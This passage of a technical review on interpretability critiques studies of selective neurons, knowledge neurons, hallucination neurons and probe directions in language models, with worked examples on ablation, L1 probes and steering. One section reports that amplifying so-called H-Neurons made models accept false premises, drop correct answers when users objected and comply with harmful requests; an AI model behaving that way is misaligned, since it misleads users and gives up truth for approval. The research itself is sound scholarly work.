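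Single ablations can also miss a unit's importance if another unit does the same job. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing two units together did more damage than removing each separately did in total. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives redundancy as one reason to distrust single ablations, and adds that such ablations can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units.

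Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need class-selective neurons by penalising class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks don't need it, and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that it does matter in the first epochs. The penalty experiments test whether networks can do without selective neurons, but a network that has learned them may still rely on them.

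### Ablating units in image networks

The best early evidence for individual units comes from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They used VGG-16, another image classifier, trained on the same 365 kinds of place, and compared the 512 units in its last convolutional layer with 1,825 visual concepts. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 1%. They divided the area where those regions overlapped with the concept by the total area covered by either, so a unit scores badly if it misses the concept or fires elsewhere. One unit detected aeroplanes, which were not among the network's training labels. A threshold on this unit alone separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

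Bau and colleagues ranked the units for each class by how much removing each one hurt the network's performance on training images, then removed groups of them and tested the network on new images. The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units kept in the layer | Ski resort against all other classes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
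| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Chance accuracy is 50% in the first column of results and 0.27% in the second. The pattern seen for ski resorts also held on average across classes. Removing each class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, and removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points on average.

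In this experiment they chose units by how much damage removing them caused, and looked at their meanings afterwards. Their experiments on image generators test the labels more strictly, because they started with units that matched a concept and checked whether the matching object changed. Removing 20 tree units from a generator of church scenes cut the tree area by more than half and left other objects intact. The generator filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added doors in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky.

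Interpretable units can have the effects that their labels predict, though most of these effects needed groups of 4 to 20 units. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the work of Morcos and colleagues with that of Bau and colleagues and conclude that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. For instance, someone who finds a selective neuron can check whether the rest of the layer still supports the computation without it.

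### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons

Language models have far too many neurons for people to inspect by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) automated the job for all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 was given texts and a neuron's activations on them, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the description, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI also cautioned that even good descriptions cover only how a neuron's activations correlate with the input text, not how the neuron affects later computation.

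Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. Neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the phrases that made them fire fitted the descriptions. One neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, which is a strict test for descriptions written mainly to fit strong activations. But even within this top group, descriptions with higher GPT-4 scores did no better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

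Part of the problem comes from the scoring method, which used ten text excerpts per neuron, five top-activating and five random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000" and "2001". The mistake lowers the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001", which will almost never happen.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the causal role that the descriptions suggest. In one example, the model reads "The year after 2023 is", but they replace a neuron's value with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, replacing the values of groups of neurons that GPT-4 had matched to each concept. On most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as random groups of the same size, and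 only the number neurons had more.

This failure is largely due to the descriptions rather than the neurons. When Huang and colleagues picked groups by how strongly and specifically the neurons fired on the relevant words in the test itself, the effects were far larger. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. That is still hundreds of neurons, and they found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. They concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding causal effects.

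### Subject–verb agreement with about 200 neurons

What activates a neuron is an indirect guide to what it does. Arora and colleagues instead chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output, and needed far fewer of them. Their main task uses four sentence templates. In the simplest, "The parents" should continue with "are", not "is". In a harder one, such as "The secretaries near the cars", the verb has to agree with the first noun, not the second. Each sentence is paired with a version whose subject is switched between singular and plural. They chose the neurons using 300 pairs per template and tested them on 40 others.

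The metric m is the difference between the model's logits (its raw scores for possible next tokens) for the correct and incorrect verb forms. To test a circuit C, Arora and colleagues fix units at their averages over the dataset and calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where each m is an average over the test sentences. In m(M) the whole model runs normally, in m(C) only the circuit does, in m(M∖C) everything except the circuit does, and in m(∅) all units are fixed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

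For example, suppose the model normally prefers the right verb by 4 and has no preference when all units are fixed. If the preference is 3.8 with only the circuit running, faithfulness is 0.95. If it is 0.4 with everything but the circuit running, completeness is 0.1. Both numbers are necessary because neurons can be redundant. If a second set of neurons could do the same job alone, the first set would still have a faithfulness of 0.95, but removing it would do no harm, so completeness would be close to 1.

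The hundredfold difference between circuits of MLP activations and circuits of MLP output coordinates is striking because each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suspect that the activations do better because they form a privileged basis.

The down-projection makes this plausible. Neuron k contributes hₖ times column k of that matrix to the MLP's output, and the column generally has non-zero entries in all 4,096 places. Keeping a neuron in the circuit therefore keeps its whole contribution, while keeping an output coordinate keeps only one entry of each neuron's contribution. If agreement depends on a few hundred neurons, recovering their contributions will take a great many output coordinates. The estimated effects fit this account, since they varied more among neurons and had more extreme values, so a short list of the largest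 ones covered more of the total. For output coordinates, the largest effects were also concentrated in the last two layers.

This matters for the earlier comparisons with SAEs, which used output coordinates as their neurons. When an SAE trained on MLP outputs needed fewer units, it was being compared with nearly arbitrary axes, so the result is not evidence about MLP neurons. *Circuit Tracing* had a different problem, according to Arora and colleagues. It used gradients to select dictionary units but selected the neurons it compared them with only by how active they were.

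**The attribution method.** Switching to MLP activations closed most of the gap with SAEs, but neuron circuits were still somewhat larger. The rest of the improvement came from a better way to choose the units. Testing every neuron by ablation would take too long, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how much m changes when a unit's value changes slightly. The usual method, integrated gradients, gives unit v the score

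(v − v′) × the average of ∂m/∂v between v′ and v,

where v′ is the unit's value on the partner sentence. Arora and colleagues averaged over ten points, which takes ten backward passes through the model, and the estimates can still be noisy in deep networks.

They replaced it with RelP, which takes one backward pass through a simplified copy of the model. The copy fixes the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation layer and the multiplier that the nonlinearity applies in each MLP at their values on the current input. This leaves one nonlinear step, because a neuron in Llama multiplies two linear functions of its input. With the multiplier s fixed, the neuron's value is h = s(g·x)(u·x), and multiplying its gradient by x gives 2h. Each MLP on a path would therefore double the score, so RelP halves the gradient there. The simplifications affect only which units get chosen, since all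 final tests use the original model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two, so the 200 may include fewer distinct neurons. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each position. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and SAEs on the residual stream not at all, so neurons then performed about as well as SAEs. The comparison was fair to the SAEs, which could include their entire reconstruction error at a position as a single unit.

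Activations also kept their advantage over outputs when the researchers chose units without the partner sentences, and in two Gemma 2 models. But the gap between neurons and SAEs closed because the search method changed while the units stayed the same. Circuit size therefore depends on the search method as well as the units, and another method might favour SAEs again.

### What a sparse circuit leaves open

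Arora and colleagues acknowledge that 200 neurons are few for a model of this size but a lot for a person to understand. When they started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%. During the test, the units outside the circuit stay at their averages over the dataset, so the circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. The other units can still supply whatever the dataset's sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next.

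Single neurons can still have large and consistent effects. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high scores and sorted 23 that had especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activations changed the model's top answer in line with the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

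The researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions by scaling the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group between zero and twice its normal value. Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL, but they used a different model and patched in values from other inputs instead of scaling. The neat division into six groups calls for more caution, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, partly for their clear descriptions.

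Some neurons in the agreement circuit are less tidy. Neuron 4,140 in layer 17 is close to the ideal, since its positive activations fall on plural nouns in several languages. But the highest-scoring neuron at the last noun of the "secretaries" template, neuron 11,158 in layer 30, is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Neuron 13,476 in the same layer is positive at the end of pairs of names such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in other languages.

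Neurons that also have uses on Russian text or pairs of names can still work well in a circuit for English agreement, because the test sentences contain neither. High faithfulness and low completeness show that the circuit is responsible for the behaviour on these sentences, but these scores would be the same whether or not each neuron had other uses. The other uses matter when someone edits the model. Zeroing neuron 11,158 to disrupt English agreement would also erase its negative values on Russian text, and the agreement test would not detect the damage.

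## What did the studies of knowledge neurons and hallucination neurons establish?

The agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 8B required about 200 neurons. Two other lines of research have made bolder claims. One is that two to five "knowledge neurons" express a given fact. The other is that "H-Neurons", which make up fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons, can predict its hallucinations and also influence its behaviour.

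Claims about knowledge neurons and hallucination neurons can mean three things. Detection means the neurons' values predict the behaviour, and control means changing those values changes it. Localisation means the behaviour depends on these particular neurons and not equally on others. A study can show detection or control without showing localisation, and this causes most of the disagreement about both kinds of neuron.

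### A few neurons per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons responsible for individual facts in BERT. BERT fills in blanks, so they tested each fact with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". The version they used has 36,864 MLP neurons at each token position. They scored every neuron at the blank with integrated gradients, which Arora and colleagues later replaced with RelP. They measured each neuron's effect on P, the probability of the correct answer, using zero as the neuron's reference value.

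For each prompt, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score. Each fact had about nine differently worded prompts. To filter out neurons that respond to the wording, the paper kept only those shared by at least 70% of a fact's prompts, then raised or lowered that threshold in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The final average was 4.13.

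The small number therefore comes from a setting of the method. The method adjusts the threshold until about four neurons are left, so a fact that depended on many more neurons could also end up with about four.

The score for a neuron with value w is also exactly P(w) − P(0), the amount P falls when that neuron alone is set to zero, because the score adds up the gradient from 0 to w. When Dai and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29% on average. Some fall was almost guaranteed, since they had chosen the neurons for this effect, but its size is still informative because four neurons out of 36,864 accounted for nearly a third of the probability. Doubling the neurons' values raised the probability by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen by how active they were lowered it by only 1.5%.

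Dai and colleagues' tests on web text depend less on how the neurons were selected. The knowledge neurons had an average value of 0.485 on texts that mentioned both parts of the fact (with the answer masked), 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the first part, and −0.018 on random texts. The neurons for Ireland's capital were strongly active on a sentence calling Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, but only weakly active on one calling it an iconic destination there. This suggests that the neurons respond to the relation as well as to the two names, though the paper shows only a few such examples.

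They also tried to change facts by editing about four neurons per fact. In the down-projection column that determines what each neuron writes, they subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But random neurons are a weak control, because the model multiplies each column by the neuron's value, and a random neuron's value is probably close to zero on most prompts. The edit would then hardly affect the output, whatever the neuron's role. Other active neurons would have made a fairer comparison.

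### The same method finds neurons for grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar. In sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", BERT had to fill in a determiner (a word such as "this" or "those") that matched the noun in number. The method selected neuron 1,094 in layer 9 for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and neuron 2,096 in layer 10 for most nouns paired with "this" or "that". It selected neither neuron for the opposite number.

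Zeroing the plural neuron affected words well beyond the four used to find it. Plural words such as "two", "both" and "several" became less likely, and most singular words became more likely. This is fairly good evidence that a single neuron can have a consistent and interpretable effect. However, "scattered" also became less likely, even though it can grammatically go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". It appears mostly with plural nouns, and Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

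The result of one neuron each for singular and plural also depended on some judgement by the researchers. Another neuron appeared for at least 90% of the nouns paired with "this" or "that", but they excluded it because it was also strong in 3% of the pairs with "these" and did not separate singular from plural well.

Zeroing the neurons shifted probabilities but seldom changed BERT's choice. In the main test, BERT preferred the correct determiner in every sentence before zeroing and in 94.8% of them afterwards, the largest drop in any reported test. Results for facts were also weak. Niu and colleagues cite measurements by Yao and co-workers in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer 1.7% to 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

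These low rates are evidence against the idea that a few neurons store a fact or a rule. They are compatible with the weaker claim that the neurons contribute to an answer that the rest of the network mostly determines. Niu and colleagues describe the neurons as places where information is concentrated.

Their best-known objection is that an edited model doesn't behave as if it had learned a new fact. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After they replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person who treats a toothache, the model still gave "dentist" for "tooth pain". Such edits worked on the original wording at least 96% of the time in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, but did much worse on these tests of symmetry and synonymy.

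However, Niu and colleagues ran these tests on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), not on edits to knowledge neurons. ROME, a method by Meng and co-workers, changes the down-projection matrix W of one MLP layer to W + uvᵀ. If h holds the values of the layer's neurons, the edit adds (v·h)u to the layer's output. The size of the change depends on the projection of h onto v, which generally involves a great many neurons, so in this report's terms ROME edits what the layer does with a direction. Its failures are a reason to doubt that editing MLP weights rewrites knowledge, but they are only indirect evidence about sets of two to five neurons.

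How much the symmetry test shows about storage is also debatable. A model might store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" separately from "Ottawa is the capital of Canada", so an edit could target the right place for the first and leave the second unchanged. Failures on the synonym test are harder to explain this way, since a model that has learned what "tooth pain" means should treat it much like "toothache".

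### Facts can be edited where they are not stored

Dai and colleagues treated successful edits as support for their choice of neurons. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this inference on whole layers instead of neurons. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. This method adds noise to the embeddings of the fact's subject, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

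Tracing effects barely predicted edit success when Hase and colleagues compared the two for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. If edits work best where the fact is stored, layers with large tracing effects should be the easiest to edit. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

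One weakness is that ROME's success rate varied little. It was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mostly that one layer. But Hase and colleagues found a similar result with three other editing methods and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task closely copied the tracing procedure by adding the same noise to the subject.

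They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has built up in others. Causal tracing would then identify where the model carries a fact, while editing would identify where one can change the output. Writing a new answer into four neurons therefore shows that those neurons can deliver an answer, but doesn't establish that they held the old one.

### How Gao and colleagues selected H-Neurons

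Gao and colleagues began their study of hallucination with detection. They asked six language models general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. They excluded questions that led to refusals or "I don't know" responses. They then used GPT-4o to mark the words in each response that stated the answer.

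They measured each neuron's contribution to the output of its MLP layer as

contribution of neuron k = |hₖ| × (length of column k of the down-projection) / (length of the MLP's output),

and averaged it over the answer's tokens. This measure depends on how much a neuron writes and ignores what it writes. Two neurons that push the answer in opposite directions can have the same score.

A logistic regression then learned a weight θₖ for every neuron to tell the answer tokens of hallucinated responses from everything else. Training minimised

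prediction error + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … ).

The second term is an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. They chose λ based on both the probe's accuracy on new data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They included the second criterion to keep generally useful neurons out of the set. Because they selected for it, good performance on TriviaQA after suppression would not be independent evidence that the neurons are specific to hallucination.

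Detection worked well given how few neurons the probes used, only about nine in Llama 3.1 8B. On new TriviaQA answers, the probes were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for probes on the same number of random neurons. They also beat the random-neuron probes in all six models on two other question sets, NQ-Open and the biomedical BioASQ. On questions about invented things, they did so in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, where their accuracy was 43%.

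Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' values by a factor between 0 and 3 and measured how often the models accepted false premises, followed misleading text, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and complied with harmful requests. All four behaviors generally became more frequent as the factor increased. They take this to mean that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user even at the expense of the truth, and that hallucination is one result of it.

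Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for detection but not for the scaling experiment. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the effect is specific to H-Neurons and how much comes from tripling the values of any similar set. They also selected the neurons based on invented answers to trivia questions, but the four outcomes they measured after scaling concern compliance. The results therefore don't yet show that scaling changes how often a model invents answers. Gao and colleagues concede that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

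### Why an L1 penalty picks one of two similar neurons

An L1 penalty is a good way to get a short list but a poor way to find out which neurons matter, because it doesn't share weight among neurons that carry the same information. Suppose neurons A and B are almost copies of each other, and B's values happen to be 1% larger than A's in the training data. The probe needs a total signal equal to A's value times 1. It can get this with any weights that satisfy

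θ_A + 1.01 θ_B = 1.

All of these weightings give the same predictions, so the probe chooses the one with the smallest penalty. The penalty is 1 with all the weight on A, 0.990 with all of it on B, and somewhere in between for any mixture, so the probe uses B alone. If A's values happen to be 1% larger in another sample, the probe uses A alone. A reader of the first result would conclude that B is a hallucination neuron and A is not, although their values differ by only 1%.

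An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, instead gives θ_A = 0.495 and θ_B = 0.500, so both neurons appear with nearly equal weights. Comparing the two penalties is therefore an easy way to check for this problem.

The arbitrary choice also matters for interventions. The probe uses only the size of each neuron's contribution, so A and B can be interchangeable as inputs to the probe even if they write quite different vectors. One might strongly affect the answer and the other hardly at all. If they write the same vector, A still produces part of the effect after B is zeroed. In either case, B's place on the list is weak evidence of what removing it would do.

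### A replication with five checks

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested whether this happens with H-Neurons. They repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, on the same three question sets. The L1 probe selected between two and ten of the 348,160 neurons each time. They then applied five checks, which they propose as a minimum standard for claims that a few neurons are responsible for a behaviour.

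| Check | Warning sign | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Do selected neurons correlate with unselected ones? | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 do |
| Does the selection stay the same on resampled data? | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Does an L2 penalty rank the same neurons highest? | Less than 50% in common | 0% to 25% |
| Does intervening on them beat random neurons from the same layers? | No fixed threshold | Accuracy 0.472, against 0.482 for random neurons |
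| Do other datasets and models give the same neurons? | Overlap at or near 0 | 0 to 0.29 between datasets |

Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.

The first three results are what one would expect if the L1 probe were choosing among similar neurons, but they don't show that the choice is completely arbitrary. With sets of ten, an overlap of 0.47 means that two selections share six or seven neurons, far more than chance would produce. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, so they are much less alike than the near-copies in the example above. Cavus and colleagues don't report how often a randomly chosen neuron correlates above 0.7 with another. With almost 350,000 candidates, that may be common.

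In Gemma, the selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, one of which, neuron 4,146 in layer 16, was also selected for BioASQ in MedGemma. No neuron was selected for all three datasets in Gemma. Cavus and colleagues suggest that the selected neurons are representatives of a larger group that carries information about hallucination.

Detection replicated, with AUROCs on Gemma of 0.811 for TriviaQA, 0.974 for BioASQ and 0.628 for NQ-Open. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. Cavus and colleagues write that two of these results exceed the original ones, but they compare the difference between AUROC and chance with the difference in accuracy between the selected neurons and random ones, and these differences are not on the same scale.

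Their evidence for control is much weaker than they suggest. Suppressing the nine neurons selected for TriviaQA lowered Gemma's accuracy from 0.496 to 0.472, but suppressing random neurons from the same layers also lowered it, to 0.482. Their significance test (p < 0.001) compared the suppressed model with the unmodified one, so it shows only that suppression had some effect. The claim depends on the difference between selected and random neurons, which is one percentage point, or five questions in a set of 500, and they report no test of it. In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 0.486 to 0.477, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 0.504, a change twice as large.

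A further problem is that suppressing these neurons lowered accuracy, when it should have reduced wrong answers if they cause hallucinations. The original claim could still hold, because Cavus and colleagues count a refusal as an incorrect answer. A less compliant model might refuse more often, and so make fewer lucky guesses but also hallucinate less. Their accuracy figures can't confirm this because they don't separate refusals from false answers.

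Doubling the neurons' values also lowered accuracy, to 0.490 in Gemma and 0.467 in MedGemma. A fall in both directions is what one would expect if any change to these neurons does some general damage. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule this out. (The original paper is itself inconsistent about the sign. The text of its methods section labels hallucinated answers as 1, while the formula gives that label to correct ones. This is probably a misprint, since amplifying the neurons made the models more compliant, as the text would predict.)

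### Do hallucination neurons work across tasks?

Gao and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA and found that the probes also worked on other questions. Cavus and colleagues found the same for all six combinations of training and test set, with AUROCs between 0.626 and 0.868. The TriviaQA probe even did better on BioASQ than on TriviaQA.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, came to the opposite conclusion, that hallucination has no universal signature and that different domains involve different neurons. They trained probes on six kinds of task in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested each probe on every task. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task a probe had been trained on and 0.563 on the others, and the gap was clear in every model.

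Their tasks make this hard to interpret. Besides trivia, they used multiple-choice questions on law and science, classifying sentiment in financial news, making everyday moral judgements and detecting vulnerable code. They labelled any wrong answer a hallucination. But a model that calls a neutral sentence about a company's earnings negative has made a mistake without inventing anything. A probe for such mistakes may have little in common with a probe for invented facts, even if hallucination does have a single signature.

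The format of the answers may also have affected the results. Some probes did far worse than chance on a new task. In one model, the probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as a sign of conflicting mechanisms, but a simpler explanation is possible. If a model answers "yes" too often about code and "no" too often about moral questions, a neuron that is active whenever the model answers "yes" would predict mistakes on code and correct answers on morality, without any link to hallucination.

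The three studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of transfer. Gao and colleagues and Cavus and colleagues both tested transfer between sets of short factual questions, mostly with success. Vaddi and Vaddi tested transfer from factual questions to quite different tasks, and TriviaQA was their only set of open-ended factual questions. Together, the results suggest that the probes generalise across factual question answering, but that we should not expect them to detect every kind of error.

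A signal that detects one kind of false detail can miss others, even within the same kind of output. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), Chen, Quan and colleagues asked models to write academic references from memory and trained separate probes to detect invented authors, titles, venues, years and identifiers. In Qwen2.5 32B, each probe worked well on its own field, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92, but was close to chance on the other four. All the examples were false details in references, so the difference between hallucination and ordinary error doesn't explain why the probes failed on other fields.

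### Do the neurons control hallucination?

Three of the later studies changed the selected neurons and measured false answers or references directly, with random neurons as a control. Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the neurons in three models by factors from 0 to 3. Setting them to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.2 percentage points, and no factor had a significant effect. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that these neurons are markers of hallucination and that its causes are spread over many more neurons.

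Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for medical questions in *Readable but Not Controllable*. They trained probes on one layer's neurons at the end of the prompt, before the model started to answer. In each of four models, a random set of 500 neurons from that layer detected hallucinations almost as well as the best probe, with AUROCs at most 0.007 lower. Careful selection made a clear difference only for sets of fewer than about 50 neurons.

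In the original study, nine selected neurons beat nine random ones, but that doesn't show that the information is confined to those nine. The same result would occur if thousands of neurons each carried a little of it, because the nine that carried the most would still beat nine chosen at random. When Vankadaru and colleagues changed activations to reduce hallucination, changing the selected neurons did not work meaningfully better than changing random ones.

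Chen and colleagues have the best evidence on the other side. They selected neurons for each field of a reference with an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties and so tends to keep similar neurons together. They also used stability selection, which favours neurons that are chosen repeatedly across different parts of the data. These two changes address the main weakness of a single L1 probe. Suppressing the selected neurons made the references more accurate, with larger gains in some fields than in others, and amplifying them increased hallucination. Removing random neurons brought no improvement. Both interventions on the selected neurons therefore had the predicted effect on the behaviour used to select them.

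It isn't clear why this worked when the other two attempts failed. The better selection method may be responsible, but Chen and colleagues also used a much larger model and studied a narrower behaviour. Neurons behind invented author names may be easier to find than neurons behind wrong answers in general.

### Which claims the evidence supports

In the table, control counts as supported only if the chosen neurons changed the behaviour in question more than comparison neurons did.

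| Study | Detection | Control | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Supported for single facts | Supported for probabilities, and for about a third of edits | Not shown, since the method fixes the number of neurons |
| Niu and colleagues | Supported for grammatical number | Probabilities shift, but answers rarely change | Evidence against storage in a few neurons |
| Hase and colleagues | Not tested | Edits work in most layers | Successful edits don't establish it |
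| Gao and colleagues | Supported for factual questions | Suggestive for compliance, without a random control | Not tested |
| Cavus and colleagues | Supported for factual questions | Not shown against random neurons | Evidence against a unique set |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Supported within a task | No effect found | Not shown |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | Supported, also with random neurons | No clear advantage over random neurons | Evidence against a small set |
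| Chen and colleagues | Supported within a field | Supported for false references | Not shown |

None of these studies intervened on unselected neurons that correlate highly with the selected ones, the comparison that would best test localisation for hallucination neurons. Cavus and colleagues propose it as a stronger version of their fourth check. If the unselected neurons had the same effect, the selected ones would be interchangeable members of a larger group. A much smaller effect would considerably strengthen the case for the selected neurons, even though an L1 probe had chosen them partly by accident.

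## Does a direction that predicts a concept also carry it for the model?

Probes on hallucination neurons predicted false answers fairly well, but changing those neurons rarely had more effect than changing random ones. Directions show the same gap between detection and control, which simple algebra can explain.

"The sentiment direction" of a model could mean three different vectors. The reading direction is the one that best predicts sentiment from the activation, and a linear probe estimates it. The writing direction is the one along which the activation moves when only the sentiment changes. The response direction is the one along which changing the activation most affects some later output. A probe's accuracy is evidence only about the reading direction.

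### Two signals in two coordinates

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, gave a simple example of how reading and writing directions come apart, as a latent's encoder and decoder vectors do. They worked on brain recordings, where one sensor might pick up a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another only the heartbeat. The same thing can happen in an activation with two coordinates,

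h₁ = c + n

h₂ = n

where c is the concept and n is something unrelated. A probe with weights (1, −1) predicts c perfectly, since h₁ − h₂ = c. It gives h₂ as much weight as h₁, although h₂ contains nothing about c, because it needs h₂ to cancel out n. The writing direction of c is (1, 0), since raising c by 1 adds 1 to h₁ and leaves h₂ alone. (To keep the numbers simple, these vectors are not scaled to length 1.)

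Suppose an experimenter steers by adding the probe's weights to the activation, which becomes (c + n + 1, n − 1). This raises the reading of c (h₁ − h₂) by 2 and lowers the reading of n (h₂) by 1. Adding (1, 0) instead raises c by 1 and leaves n unchanged. Adding half the probe vector would also raise c by 1, but it would still lower n by a half.

How adding a vector v to h affects the model's behaviour depends on what the later layers do with h. If they compute r·h for some vector r, called the response direction, then adding v changes the result by r·v.

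| Later layers compute | Response direction | Effect of adding (1, −1) | Effect of adding (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ − h₂, which is c | (1, −1) | +2 | +1 |
| h₁, which is c + n | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| h₂, which is n | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, the later layers don't use c, yet adding the probe vector changes their output. An experimenter with a perfect probe and a steering effect could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses c. Steering along (1, 0) would reveal the mistake. Training a direction to affect the output, instead of to predict the concept, doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. In a real model the later layers are also nonlinear, so the response direction changes from input to input.

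A classifier can even give its largest weight to a coordinate that has no information about the concept. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two experimental conditions differ only in channel 1. Channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and channel 2 has almost none, but the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, and its output has a correlation of 0.92. They warn that a surgeon who treated such weights as a map of brain function might cut in the wrong place.

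Haufe and colleagues also show that the writing direction is proportional to Σw, where w is the probe's weight vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. When c and n are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so w = (1, −1) gives Σw = (1, 0). The probe's weights can be used as the writing direction only if the coordinates are uncorrelated, which is unusual in brain recordings and no more likely in a language model.

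For a concept that is either present or absent, a common shortcut is to subtract the mean activation without the concept from the mean activation with it. This difference in means also includes whatever varies with the concept in the data. If n is higher by k in texts with the concept, the difference is (1 + k, k), and steering along it changes n as well. The perfect probe is still (1, −1) in that case, because its second component cancels n.

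### Directions for measuring and for intervening

These directions are convenient to study in a language model's last layer because its response directions are known. The model has a fixed vector γ for each word, and the word's logit is the product h·γ. The difference between the logits for "queen" and "king" is therefore h·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

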